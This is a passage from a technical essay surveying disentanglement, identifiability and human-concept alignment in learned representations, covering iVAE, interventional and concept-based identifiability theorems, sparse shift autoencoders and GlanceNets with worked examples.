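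On a scatter plot, such features fill a rectangle, though not necessarily evenly. Suppose one feature ranges from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 2, and we replace them with their sum and difference. The sum can be 4 only if both features are 2, so the difference must then be 0, whereas a sum of 1 forces the difference to be 1. The points now fill a tilted shape instead of a rectangle, which reveals the mixing. This check would not detect the 45-degree rotation of two Gaussian factors, because Gaussians are unbounded.

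Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score measures the gap between the region the data occupy and the full rectangle. They tested it on pairs of representations. In each pair, one representation consisted of the true factors, sampled with a correlation above 0.8, and the other was a nonlinear mixture of those factors. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score identified the unmixed representation.

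| Data set | Independence of support | Total correlation | Interventional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.8 | 85.8 | 100 |
| SmallNORB | 96.8 | 7.0 | 100 |
| dSprites | 98.0 | 16.2 | 100 |
| Cars3D | 89.2 | 9.0 | 100 |

Guessing would give 50%, so total correlation did worse than chance on three of the four data sets, where it usually favored the mixture. This is the two-bit problem on a larger scale. Interventional robustness got a perfect result, but this is less impressive because the score is computed using the true factors.

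When positivity holds, independent support is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. The code made of S and S XOR P mixes the factors, yet it passes the check because all four combinations of its values occur. Without positivity, a perfect representation can fail the check. In CANDLE, for example, some scenes never contain large objects, so some combinations of the true factors never occur, and a perfect representation of them would look entangled.

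### Separating content from style

Many users don't need every factor in its own variable. Someone who sorts balls by size only needs variables that position doesn't affect. Marconato and colleagues call this content–style separation and treat it as a special case of disentanglement. They divide the factors into content, which matters for the task, and style, which does not. M separates the two if some block of its variables has an expected worst case of zero when the content is fixed and the style changes. The variables inside that block may mix different content factors, and the remaining variables may respond to both content and style. With size as content and position as style, even the code (S, S XOR P) satisfies this definition, because position doesn't affect its first variable.

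von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, connect this idea to a common way of training image networks. Developers crop or recolour each picture and train the network to represent the altered copies alike. The study treats each copy as a counterfactual in which somebody changed the style and left the content alone. Marconato and colleagues require that neither block affect the other, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues allow content to cause style, as a ball's temperature affects its colour.

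In the simulations, the learned variables explained 99% of the variation in content. They explained only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when content influenced style and there was statistical dependence within the blocks. Variables that contain only content can still predict style when content is one of its causes, so a purely statistical check would wrongly suggest that the network had failed to discard style. Forcing the style to change would leave these variables unchanged.

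The method worked less reliably with ordinary image edits. On rendered pictures of objects, it scored 1.00 for recovering the type of object when the researchers changed the hues of the object and lights before rendering, but only 0.42 when they distorted the colours of the finished image, which did not isolate the intended factor.

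## Identifiability: recovering the variables that generated the data

Calculating an interventional robustness score requires the true factors, which a user of an unfamiliar network doesn't have. Identifiability theorists try to avoid this requirement with a proof. If only one set of underlying variables fits the data and some stated assumptions, then any model that fits the data must have recovered that set, and a user can interpret the model's variables without testing each one.

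Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, give the strict definition. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if

p_θ(X) = p_θ′(X) for all X implies θ = θ′,

so two versions that produce the same inputs with the same probabilities must be the same version. The 45-degree rotation showed that an ordinary VAE fails this test. Even a good model fails it in a trivial way, because no photograph can reveal whether size should be variable 1 or variable 2. Most theorems therefore promise recovery up to a stated ambiguity.

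| Ambiguity | Relation between M and G | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, scaling and shift | Mⱼ = aⱼ G_π(j) + bⱼ | Order, units, sign and zero point |
| Component-wise | Mⱼ = ψⱼ(G_π(j)) | The same, and the spacing of each scale |
| Block-wise | M_B(k) = Ψₖ(G_B(π(k))) | Any mixing inside a block |
| Linear | M = AG + c | Any linear mixing of all the factors |

Here π is a reordering, ψⱼ is an invertible function of one number, Ψₖ is an invertible function of a whole block of variables, and A is an invertible matrix. Li and colleagues say the block-wise form is weaker than the component-wise form but often more realistic.

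For the metal balls, a component-wise guarantee means some learned variable follows temperature and nothing else. The user still has to find out which variable, whether higher values mean hotter, and whether equal steps in the variable correspond to equal changes in degrees. If size and position form a block, a block-wise guarantee allows the 45-degree rotation inside that block. A linear guarantee allows such mixing among all the variables, so it is usually only a first step in a proof.

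### Something recorded with each input

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. The impossibility result for the VAE also applies to ICA when the mixing is nonlinear, so Khemakhem and colleagues add a variable U, the label or session recorded with each input. They require the sources to be independent given U and their distribution to change with U.

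For example, suppose size G₁ and position G₂ are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1 in the morning. In the afternoon the photographer uses a more varied box of balls, which raises the variance of size to 4. The rotated pair (G₁ + G₂)/√2 and (G₂ − G₁)/√2 is uncorrelated in the morning, but in the afternoon its covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A model that requires independence within each session therefore rules out the rotation. If the afternoon balls were only larger on average, with the same variance, the rotated pair would be uncorrelated in both sessions and the model could not rule out the rotation.

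The general version, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, gives each factor a distribution from the exponential family:

p(G | U) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(Gᵢ)/Zᵢ(U)] · exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(Gᵢ) λᵢⱼ(U)].

The functions Tᵢⱼ are fixed summaries of a factor, k of them per factor, and the λᵢⱼ are settings that depend on U. (Qᵢ is a fixed weighting and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one.) For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, k is 2 and the summaries are Gᵢ and Gᵢ². The variability condition says that there must be nk + 1 values of U, for n factors, such that the matrix

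L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀))

is invertible. In words, the sessions must change the settings in as many separate ways as there are settings. Two Gaussian factors with changing means and variances need five suitable sessions, so one morning and one afternoon do not meet the condition. The small case above got by with two because it had to exclude only a rotation, while the theorem has to exclude nonlinear mixtures too.

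If the condition holds and the map from factors to inputs is injective (different factors never give the same noise-free input), the learned summaries equal the true ones up to an invertible linear map. With two or more summaries per factor and some smoothness, the remaining ambiguity is only component-wise. The same is true with a single summary per factor if it is not monotonic, such as Gᵢ². The exception is Gaussian factors when only their means change, as the rotation showed.

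Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on five artificial sources, mixed by a small neural network and divided into 40 segments. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true source with a learned variable and averages the correlations between them. The iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. This is the easiest kind of test for such a method, because the artificial data satisfies its assumptions. The published version of the study also extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the authors later found and disclosed an error in that proof.

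Independence given U is the restrictive assumption. It fits the size and position of the balls but rules out temperature and colour, which remain dependent given U because a hot ball glows in every session.

### Interventions as data

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, drop the independence assumption and use data from interventions. The first step of their two-step proof assumes that the inputs are a polynomial function of the factors, with coefficients that make the function injective, and that the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. With one factor and degree two, both M and M² must be polynomials in G of degree at most two. If M had degree two, M² would have degree four, so M must be linear in G. In general, this step recovers the factors up to a linear map and a shift.

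The second step removes the mixing. For temperature T and colour C, the first step leaves

M₁ = αT + βC + b₁,  M₂ = γT + δC + b₂.

Now somebody forces the temperature to one value and takes many photographs. Training requires some learned variable, say M₁, to be constant across them. Colour still varies because some balls are painted, so β must be zero. A second set of photographs, with the colour forced to one value, shows in the same way that γ must be zero. Only the order, scale and shift of the learned variables remain undetermined. The learner has to know which photographs belong together, but not which factor was forced or to what value.

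The theorem is less causal than its name suggests, because its argument requires only that one factor stay fixed while the others vary freely enough. Ahuja and colleagues note that it also covers ordinary photographs selected because they share a value, such as a background colour. They also show that independent support, the property Wang and Jordan proposed as a check, is sufficient under the polynomial assumption without any interventions.

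Forcing a factor to an exact value is often impossible. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, allow noisier interventions but assume that everything is linear. They distinguish a soft intervention, which changes how a variable depends on its causes, from a perfect one, which removes that dependence but may leave the variable random. One of their numerical examples translates easily to the metal ball. Measure colour on a scale where redder is lower, and let

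C := −T + N_C,  X₁ = 2T − 2C,  X₂ = −T + 2C,

where T and N_C are independent with variance 1, and X₁ and X₂ are two sensor readings. Substituting for C gives

X₁ = 4T − 2N_C,  X₂ = −3T + 2N_C.

A rival model treats this second pair of equations as the true description. It has two unrelated causes, T and N_C, and temperature has no effect on colour. Both models predict the same readings. Reducing the variance of temperature to ¼ doesn't distinguish them, since both then predict variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7. The rival's second variable, N_C, equals C + T, the part of the colour that temperature doesn't explain. This variable is independent of temperature, so an independence penalty would be lower for the rival model.

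Painting the balls rules out the rival model. Suppose each ball gets a random colour with variance 1, whatever its temperature. Under the true model, X₁ then has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. Under the rival model, temperature alone contributes 16, and no intervention on N_C can bring the total below that. More generally, once the learner has found T, the other variable must be C + γT up to scale. Its covariance with T in the painted sample is γ, and a perfect intervention on colour requires this covariance to be zero, so γ = 0.

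The learner can find T without labels using the method of Squires and colleagues, which compares the inverse covariance matrices of the readings before and after an intervention. In the temperature experiment, all four entries rise by exactly 3. A matrix of equal entries has rank 1 and identifies the sum X₁ + X₂, which equals T. In their model, a difference of rank 1 means that the intervention's target has no causes among the hidden variables, while rank 2, as in the case of painting, means that it has some.

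One perfect intervention on each hidden variable, together with observational data, is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to recover the variables and the causal graph. Suitable soft interventions reveal only which variables are upstream of which. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the perfect-intervention result to cases with more hidden variables than observed ones, where covariances no longer suffice and the noise must be non-Gaussian. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) belongs to a branch of work that does not assume a fixed functional form such as linearity.

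Relaxing the assumptions usually weakens the result. When the map from factors to inputs is smooth and invertible but not polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues need many forced values per factor and recover the factors approximately. For imperfect interventions, they recover the factors in blocks, provided the intervention makes the target's range independent of its causes. How selective the interventions are also matters. Squires and colleagues suggest applying their work to cells exposed to different small molecules, but each molecule would have to alter a single mechanism, and they concede that many will not.

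### Recovering only the concepts somebody wants

Photographs and text may have thousands of factors, so one intervention per factor is a lot to require. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, does not try to recover them all. It assumes that an input X = f(Z) has some underlying representation Z, which need not be causal or understandable, and that the concepts people care about are linear in Z. A concept is a linear map A, and an input satisfies it with value b if AZ = b. For a one-dimensional concept such as redness, the map is a vector a, and the images with redness b are those whose Z lies on the flat surface ⟨a, Z⟩ = b. The concept "small dark red objects" needs two such vectors, one for redness and one for size.

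The data come from filtering. A researcher starts with a general collection and assembles further sets by keeping the inputs that seem to show a concept at some value. Because people judge concepts imperfectly, the filter is soft:

p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) · ∏ₖ q((AZ − b)ₖ),

where q is a Gaussian centred on zero. Dividing this density by p(Z) cancels the unknown distribution of the general collection, and the logarithm of what is left is a quadratic function of the concept values. The proof works with these ratios, so p can have almost any shape.

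Rajendran and colleagues prove that n one-dimensional concepts can be recovered from the general collection and typically n + 1 filtered sets. A model with 1,000 underlying dimensions and five wanted concepts needs about seven datasets, whereas intervening on every factor would take about 1,000. The filtered sets must differ enough in which concepts they select on and at what values. For any two concepts, some set must select on the first but not the second, since a learner that sees large objects only when they are red can't separate "large" from "red". Under these conditions, the value of each wanted concept can be recovered for every input, up to order, scale and shift. The theorem does not determine the rest of Z.

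Their tests support the geometry better than they support the theorem. On artificial data with two to four concepts, the MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98. They then examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, because a caption acts roughly like a filter. They used labelled pictures of simple objects to fit a direction for each property. On new pictures, the values for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids clustered around separate levels, and the two models' values were roughly linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. But because they used labels to fit the directions, these results show that the concepts are approximately linear in CLIP and provide little evidence about whether a learner could find them unaided. Rajendran and colleagues also say that CLIP's training does not match their setting.

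Their language-model test concerns steering, in which a developer adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. An existing method averages the activation differences between true and false answers to the same questions, which should cancel everything except truthfulness. Their variant gives more weight to training questions that resemble the current one. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), another version of the same study, reports the results for an early LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness was 25.7% without steering, 28.8% with the best version of the existing method and 29.5% with theirs. These results are weak evidence for the theory, because their variant gained only 0.7 points over the existing method and disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more (a divergence of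 0.41 against 0.27).

### Pairs of texts that differ in a few ways

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts instead of filtered sets. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three differ between them. If activations are linear in the concepts, the difference between the two activation vectors depends only on those three. The autoencoder therefore learns to compress such differences, using as few non-zero variables as it can.

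Sparsity can then make the concepts identifiable, as interventions did for the balls. Suppose some pairs differ only in colour and others only in texture. A correct code has one non-zero variable per pair, whereas a code that stores the sum and difference of the two changes has two. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every mixture of the concepts increases the average number of non-zero variables, so the sparsest exact solution recovers the concepts up to order and scale. Each concept must sometimes stay fixed while the others change, but the concepts may be correlated and several may change at once.

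They compared the method with ordinary sparse autoencoders on a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the MCC against concept labels. GemmaScope is a published set of sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
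| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for correlated concepts in simple word pairs, where the theory predicts it, and almost vanishes for truthfulness and refusal. The MCC is an imperfect measure. Higher scores generally went with more accurate steering, but when the researchers gave the autoencoder more variables than there were changing concepts, steering improved while the MCC fell substantially. Perhaps a user who only wants to steer doesn't need full recovery.

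The pairs also determine which variables the method can separate. Joshi and colleagues point out in *Position* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot recover either one separately, so what it can recover always depends on the variation somebody can observe.

### A common framework, sparse hierarchies and next-word prediction

The ratio that cancels the unknown distribution in Rajendran and colleagues' proof turns up in many of these results. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, build a general theory on it. In their models an attribute, such as the photography session, selects a modulator, for example a shift in the average size of the balls. The modulator determines the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts generate the input. For an attribute a and a reference attribute a₀, the attribute potential is

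log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Two models that agree on all the observed inputs must be related by a transformation of the concepts that preserves every observed potential. Identifying the concepts then means showing that only harmless transformations preserve these potentials. The iVAE and several interventional theorems fit this pattern, although showing this requires a separate argument in each case.

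The framework also addresses extrapolation. Two models may match on the morning and afternoon sessions but differ on an evening session that neither was trained on. Yi and colleagues prove that the models match on the evening session exactly when the transformation also preserves that session's potential. This result is useful to anyone who wants to rely on a representation under new conditions. It has little to do with human understanding, since the framework counts any hidden variable as a "concept".

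Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, start from causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. They reverse the usual hierarchy and treat a high-level concept as an effect of its parts. For example, "bicycle" selects arrangements in which the wheels, frame and handlebars fit together, which explains the dependence between the parts without requiring a causal arrow between every pair. They prove component-wise recovery of the concepts when the distributions are smooth, the inputs preserve the information in the concepts, and the graph is sufficiently sparse. They apply the idea to image generators that turn noise into a picture in steps, reading abstract concepts from the noisy early steps and details from the later ones, and use the sparse graphs they extract to edit images. The approach still assumes that the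 sparsest graph is the true one.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, ask what next-word prediction itself makes a language model represent. They treat concepts as discrete hidden variables zᵢ, such as tense or topic, that generate both a text and its next word. If the text almost determines the concepts, and next words are diverse enough but change the probabilities of concepts only slightly, then the model's representation is approximately

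A · [log p(z₁ | text); …; log p(z_ℓ | text)] + b.

The learned representation is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This theorem defines what a developer should recover by unmixing the representation, which ordinary sparse autoencoders leave undefined. It also implies that the developer should make the probabilities sparse rather than their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present. The theorem doesn't provide a method for unmixing, so Liu and colleagues rely on sparsity. They concede that with limited data several sparse solutions may fit equally well, some of them meaningless.

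### The claim about understanding

Proponents expect recovery to make interpretation trustworthy. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues argue that a method without a guarantee may find different variables in each training run, so an explanation based on one run describes a chance result. Kong and colleagues worry that without theory, interpretations reflect the analyst's own bias. Both points are fair, and ordinary sparse autoencoders are unstable in the way the first describes. Recovery therefore removes one obstacle to understanding, but concluding that a person will understand the recovered variables also requires assuming that the person would recognise the true variables.

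Most of this research starts from that premise. *Position*, by Joshi and colleagues, describes the field as generally assuming hidden variables that are both true and understandable to humans. Liu and colleagues define each value of a concept as a distinct attribute that humans can interpret. The assumption is plausible for size and position, but much less so for the chemistry of a ripening apple, which most people would not understand even if an identifiable model recovered it perfectly.

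Rajendran and colleagues see no reason why a large set of true factors should be understandable. They also note that people can invent unlimited concepts, most of which will match no true factor. Their alternative includes human perception through the data, because q describes how likely the data collector is to perceive the concept in an input. If a colour-blind person collected the "red" photographs, the filtered sets would be different, and the theorem would recover whatever property that person sorted by.

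## Concept alignment: a causal definition with a human observer

In Rajendran and colleagues' theorem, a person affects the result only by deciding which pictures go into which set. Marconato and colleagues include the person in the causal model as a second observer alongside the machine. In their account, a machine variable is understandable to someone who can attach one of their own words to it without changing what the word means. They call this relation alignment, which is unrelated to whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended.

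Concept alignment also differs from representational alignment, which measures how similarly two systems arrange the same inputs. According to *Concept Alignment* (2024), such similarity does not guarantee that a model uses human-understandable concepts. For example, the 45-degree rotation of the size and position axes leaves the distance between any two balls unchanged, so a distance-based comparison gives a perfect match even though both rotated variables mix size with position.

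### GlanceNets: aligning the machine with the world

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) introduced an earlier, simpler form of the definition in *GlanceNets*. They wanted to improve on concept bottleneck models, which are prone to concept leakage. Nobody can observe a user's concepts directly, so they substituted some of the generative factors, which they assumed the user already understands, such as the position of an object or the hair colour in a portrait. Learned variables are aligned if each depends on only one of these factors and follows it monotonically, always rising or always falling as the factor increases.

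A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. Its representation M has two parts. The first, M_J, holds the concepts, and the classifier, a single linear layer, uses only these. The second holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, and the user does not have to understand it. Training maximises

E[log p(X | M) + log p(Y | M_J)] − β · KL(q(M | X) ‖ p(M | Y)) − γ · Ω,

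where Y is the class of the picture. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction and classification. The third is the β-VAE's penalty with one change: the prior has a separate Gaussian for each class, and the centre of that Gaussian serves as the class's prototype.

The last term, Ω, compares the concept variables with human labels. Only some of the pictures need labels. For a label g between 0 and 1, the penalty is smallest when σ(Mⱼ) = g, where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because σ always rises, this term pushes Mⱼ to rise with g, so the labels encourage monotonicity as well as separation.

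To limit concept leakage, a GlanceNet also rejects unfamiliar inputs. It accepts an input only if the input's code is close enough to a class prototype and the decoder rebuilds the input well enough. Both thresholds are chosen to accept 95% of the training pictures. A network trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its code is far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the decoder rebuilds it badly.

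A year later, Marconato and colleagues listed two weaknesses of the design. It aligns the machine with the factors behind the image, although understanding depends on the person's own concepts. It also needs a moderate number of labels, and they considered getting these from the person an open problem. The design also requires that the understandable factors not affect one another, a restriction the 2022 paper had already acknowledged.

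### Two observers of the same input

The 2023 model has four steps:

- G ~ p(G | C)
- X ~ p(X | G)
- M ~ p(M | X)
- H ~ p(H | X)

C stands for the confounders, and ~ means that the variable on the left comes from the distribution on the right. The machine and the person both receive X, and neither has access to the other's variables. Alignment is a property of the map from H to M. For each combination of concept values, this map gives the distribution of M over the inputs the person would describe with those values.

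H can differ from G because the person perceives less than the world contains. A machine variable that separates red balls from green ones of the same brightness may follow a generative factor perfectly, yet match nothing in the vocabulary of a colour-blind person who cannot tell the two apart. H can also contain properties that G lacks. According to Marconato and colleagues, the biological processes of ripening cause an apple's appearance and redness does not, but people understand redness easily because it has been useful to them in evolution and culture.

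People also differ in which concepts they understand. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that the patient would not understand. The preprint calls the concepts in H understandable by definition, and the published version adds "to the human they belong to".

With that stipulation, the theory takes a set of understood concepts, such as redness, as given, without addressing the hard question of what makes them understandable. A machine variable counts as aligned only if it matches one of these concepts. A variable that tracks something new and useful, as the β-VAE's variable for the style of chair legs may have done, is therefore misaligned until somebody learns the concept and H grows to include it.

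### Turning knobs

Marconato and colleagues use an imaginary control panel to explain "name transfer", in which a machine's variables take on a person's names for concepts. The person has one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. Turning a knob is an intervention on that concept. If the person can work out which variable belongs to which knob, the variable takes the knob's name.

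Suppose the display shows (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) for one of the metal balls. The person turns the size knob from small to large, and the display changes to (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Only the second number changed, so the person calls it "size" and remembers that it falls as the balls get larger. The position knob changes only the first number, so the person calls that one "position". Neither knob changes the third number, so it stays unnamed.

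Real systems have no such panel. Developers collect or construct inputs with human labels, run them through the network and look for variables that match the labels. This substitute is weaker if they merely collect the inputs. In the photographer's archive, size and position are correlated, so both variables tend to change when the size label changes. A knob for size would move only one. (Whether a knob can control a concept at all, as opposed to a physical property, is a further problem.)

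### The definition

Let J be the set of machine variables that ought to be understandable. They are aligned with a person's concepts if each of them can take the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ), for every j in J.

The index π(j) picks out the concept that variable j follows, μⱼ describes how it follows that concept, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- D1: Every concept has at least one variable, and as long as somebody holds concept π(j) fixed, Mⱼ stays unchanged even when others forcibly change the remaining concepts.
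- D2: The average of Mⱼ over the noise is strictly monotonic. Either E[μⱼ(h′, Nⱼ)] > E[μⱼ(h, Nⱼ)] whenever h′ > h, or the reverse inequality holds whenever h′ > h.

Marconato and colleagues first state this definition for generative factors G that a person understands, and then replace G with H. For an after-the-fact extractor, the extracted variables replace M.

Both conditions help the person transfer names to the variables. If a variable blends colour with shape, the person can't tell which of the two names to give it, so D1 rules out blending. D2 ensures that the person can predict which way the variable will move. Reordering and rescaling the concepts satisfies both conditions, and so does a curved scale that always increases or always decreases. Several variables may follow the same concept, such as one in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, because the person can trace each of them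 to temperature. D2 also excludes the variable that always equals 7, which passed the test for interventional disentanglement.

Because D2 concerns averages, it allows noise, such as variation from one training run to another. It sets no upper limit on that noise, which may make it too permissive. For example, a variable equal to the temperature level, from 1 to 5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 50 satisfies D2, because its average rises by exactly 1 per level. But a person would need about 1,250 pictures of the coldest balls and 1,250 of the hottest before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error.

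### Why D1 is interventional disentanglement

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 holds exactly when the representation is disentangled in the interventional sense, meaning that for every variable, the expected worst-case disagreement (EMPIDA) is zero for some factor. They state both directions of the proof for the factors G.

Under D1, Mⱼ depends only on Gᵢ and noise, with i = π(j). If we force Gᵢ to the value g and let the other factors vary, the distribution of Mⱼ is p(Mⱼ | g) averaged over those factors. This average equals p(Mⱼ | g) because p(Mⱼ | g) does not depend on them. If we also force the other factors to g′, the distribution is still p(Mⱼ | g). The two distributions agree for every g and g′, so the worst disagreement is zero.

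For the other direction, suppose EMPIDA is zero for Mⱼ and Gᵢ, but Mⱼ also responds to some other factor. With Gᵢ held at g, there are again two distributions to compare:

- If the other factors vary freely, Mⱼ has the average of p(Mⱼ | g, g₋ᵢ) over their values g₋ᵢ.
- If somebody forces them to g′, Mⱼ has the distribution p(Mⱼ | g, g′).

EMPIDA takes the largest gap over all g′, so it can be zero only if all the second distributions equal the average, and so equal one another. But then changing the other factors would make no difference to Mⱼ, which contradicts the assumption.

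The argument covers only the part of D1 about isolation. Two variables that both copy size have an EMPIDA of zero, but they violate D1 because they leave position without a variable. This gap is small and easy to close by adding to the definition of disentanglement the requirement that every factor have a variable. The more important consequence is that disentanglement places no condition on the shape of μⱼ, so alignment is strictly stronger if any variable can satisfy D1 but not D2.

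### A scrambled temperature variable

One such variable stores five equally common temperature levels like this:

| Temperature level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine variable | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Each temperature level has its own code, so the variable keeps all log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the temperature. It responds to nothing else, so it passes D1 and has the maximum interventional robustness score of 1. Another network could recover the temperature from it without error.

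A person turning the temperature knob one step at a time would see the variable go up, down, up and down again. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, puts a number on this. The differences between level and code are −2, −3, 2, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 26, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3.

Without noise, D2 requires a correlation of 1 or −1, so the variable fails. If a linear classifier gives it a positive weight, the classifier's score is highest at level 2 and lowest at level 3, and a user learns nothing about heat from an explanation such as "the score rose because the temperature variable rose".

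D2 is deliberately cautious, and Marconato and colleagues describe monotonicity as a conservative guarantee that a human can transfer names. Someone could memorise a table of five scrambled codes, so the value of monotonicity is clearer with a hundred levels. A user who knows a monotonic variable's codes for levels 40 and 60 knows roughly where the codes in between lie, whereas they would have to learn a scrambled variable's codes one by one.

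A network can also pass the isolation test while discarding most of a concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that looks at two handwritten digits and has to determine whether their sum is odd. It can get every answer right by storing only whether each digit is odd. Each variable depends on a single digit, so the network passes the test. But the variable alternates between 0 and 1 as the digit goes from 0 to 9, so nobody can use it to tell a 3 from a 7. Ordinary training on correct answers can produce this fault, whereas I constructed the scrambled temperature by hand, using five arbitrary codes.

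### How alignment compares with identifiability

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues described identifiability as a stronger condition that entails alignment. Whether it does depends on which ambiguities the theorem leaves. If a theorem guarantees recovery of the factors up to order, scale and shift, each variable is a straight-line function of one factor, and both D1 and D2 follow. Many theorems guarantee only the component-wise form, Mⱼ = ψⱼ(G_π(j)) with any invertible ψⱼ. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review, uses this form as its definition of disentanglement.

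The scrambled code is invertible because each of the five levels has its own code, so a guarantee of the component-wise form allows it. Bortolotti and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the definition of alignment, explicitly accept such codes. For discrete concepts, they say a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to order and an invertible function of each, and its final layer undoes those changes. The scrambled temperature passes this test if the final layer unscrambles it. Storing only whether a digit is odd fails because it loses information.

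The difference between invertible and monotonic maps mostly disappears when the factors are continuous. A continuous function that rises and then falls takes some value twice, so it can't be invertible, and every continuous invertible function of one number is monotonic. An invertible function can therefore scramble the order of a factor's values only if the values are discrete or the function has jumps. *TRACE* (2026), which studies causal variables that change over time, includes strict monotonicity in its definition of a component-wise invertible map. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* requires smooth functions with smooth inverses, which has the same effect.

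For continuous factors, a component-wise theorem of this kind therefore establishes both D1 and D2, but only relative to G. Marconato and colleagues similarly note that identifiability with monotonic functions has the same form as alignment but refers to the factors behind the data rather than to anyone's concepts.

### Concepts in blocks

D1 is too strict for some codes that people can read easily. A network may store an object's shape as a one-hot code of three variables: (1, 0, 0) for a cube, (0, 1, 0) for a ball and (0, 0, 1) for a cone. Or it may store a position in polar coordinates, as a distance from the origin and an angle. A ball at (3, 4) then has distance 5 and angle 53°. Moving it sideways to (0, 4) changes the distance to 4 and the angle to 90°. One knob has changed both variables, and each variable responds to two knobs.

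Block-wise alignment allows this. It divides the concepts and the machine variables into blocks and requires

M_B = μ_B(H_Π(B), N_B), for every block B of machine variables,

where Π(B) is the matching block of concepts. D1 now says that each block of variables depends on only one block of concepts, although mixing inside a block is fine. D2 says that the average of μ_B must be invertible, and that the person must be able to simulate it, meaning that they can anticipate how the variables will respond to a change in the concepts. The person transfers names block by block.

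Simulation replaces monotonicity because a map between whole blocks has no single direction in which to rise or fall. Marconato and colleagues give rotating and shifting a coordinate system as an example of a map that people can follow. Their counterexample is a conformal map, which preserves angles but can stretch distances unevenly. One such map squares a position written as a complex number, sending (3, 4) to (−7, 24) and (4, 4) to (0, 32). The map is invertible for positions with positive coordinates, but few people could guess where the next step to the right will lead.

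They also say that concepts in a block should be semantically compatible. Nose shape and sky colour, for example, should not share a block, because a user would struggle to work out how the network had mixed them. But the mathematics defines neither compatibility nor which concepts belong in which block, so someone could put all of a person's concepts into a single block. D1 would then exclude only information from outside the person's vocabulary, and any other constraint would have to come from simulation.

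That makes simulation the most important term in the block-wise definition, and it is also the least precise. Which maps a person can simulate depends on what they know and how much they can hold in mind. Polar coordinates may be easy for an engineer but not for a child. The preprint describes compatibility as a psychological issue and proposes user studies to find out which maps people can simulate. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to give a single accepted definition that accounts for the user's understanding.

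### Concepts that affect one another

So far, changing one variable has left the others unchanged. But heating a metal ball also changes its colour. A person who knows this expects the machine's colour variable to respond to heat, and would hesitate to call a variable "temperature" if changing it affected nothing else. Marconato and colleagues argue that block-wise alignment already covers this case, because the definition assumes nothing about causal relations between blocks.

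In their example, M₁ is the temperature in Celsius, M₃ is the temperature in Fahrenheit and M₂ is the colour. Let M₂ be 1 for a ball that looks red and 0 otherwise. With the proportions from the metal-ball model, the display behaves like this:

| Intervention | M₁ and M₃ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a cold ball | Rise | Average rises from 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Paint a ball red | Unchanged | Becomes 1 |
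| Heat a ball while holding its colour fixed | Rise | Unchanged |

The first row doesn't violate D1, which concerns only what happens to M₂ while the colour stays fixed. The third row tests that, and M₂ passes. In symbols,

p(M | do(H_B := h)) = E[p(M | H)],

where the average runs over the concepts as they are after the intervention. Heat reaches M₂ by changing the colour of the ball, so the machine needs no causal link of its own between M₁ and M₂. (If the machine does have a causal model of its own, a stricter condition, aligned causal abstraction, asks whether that model predicts the same effects.)

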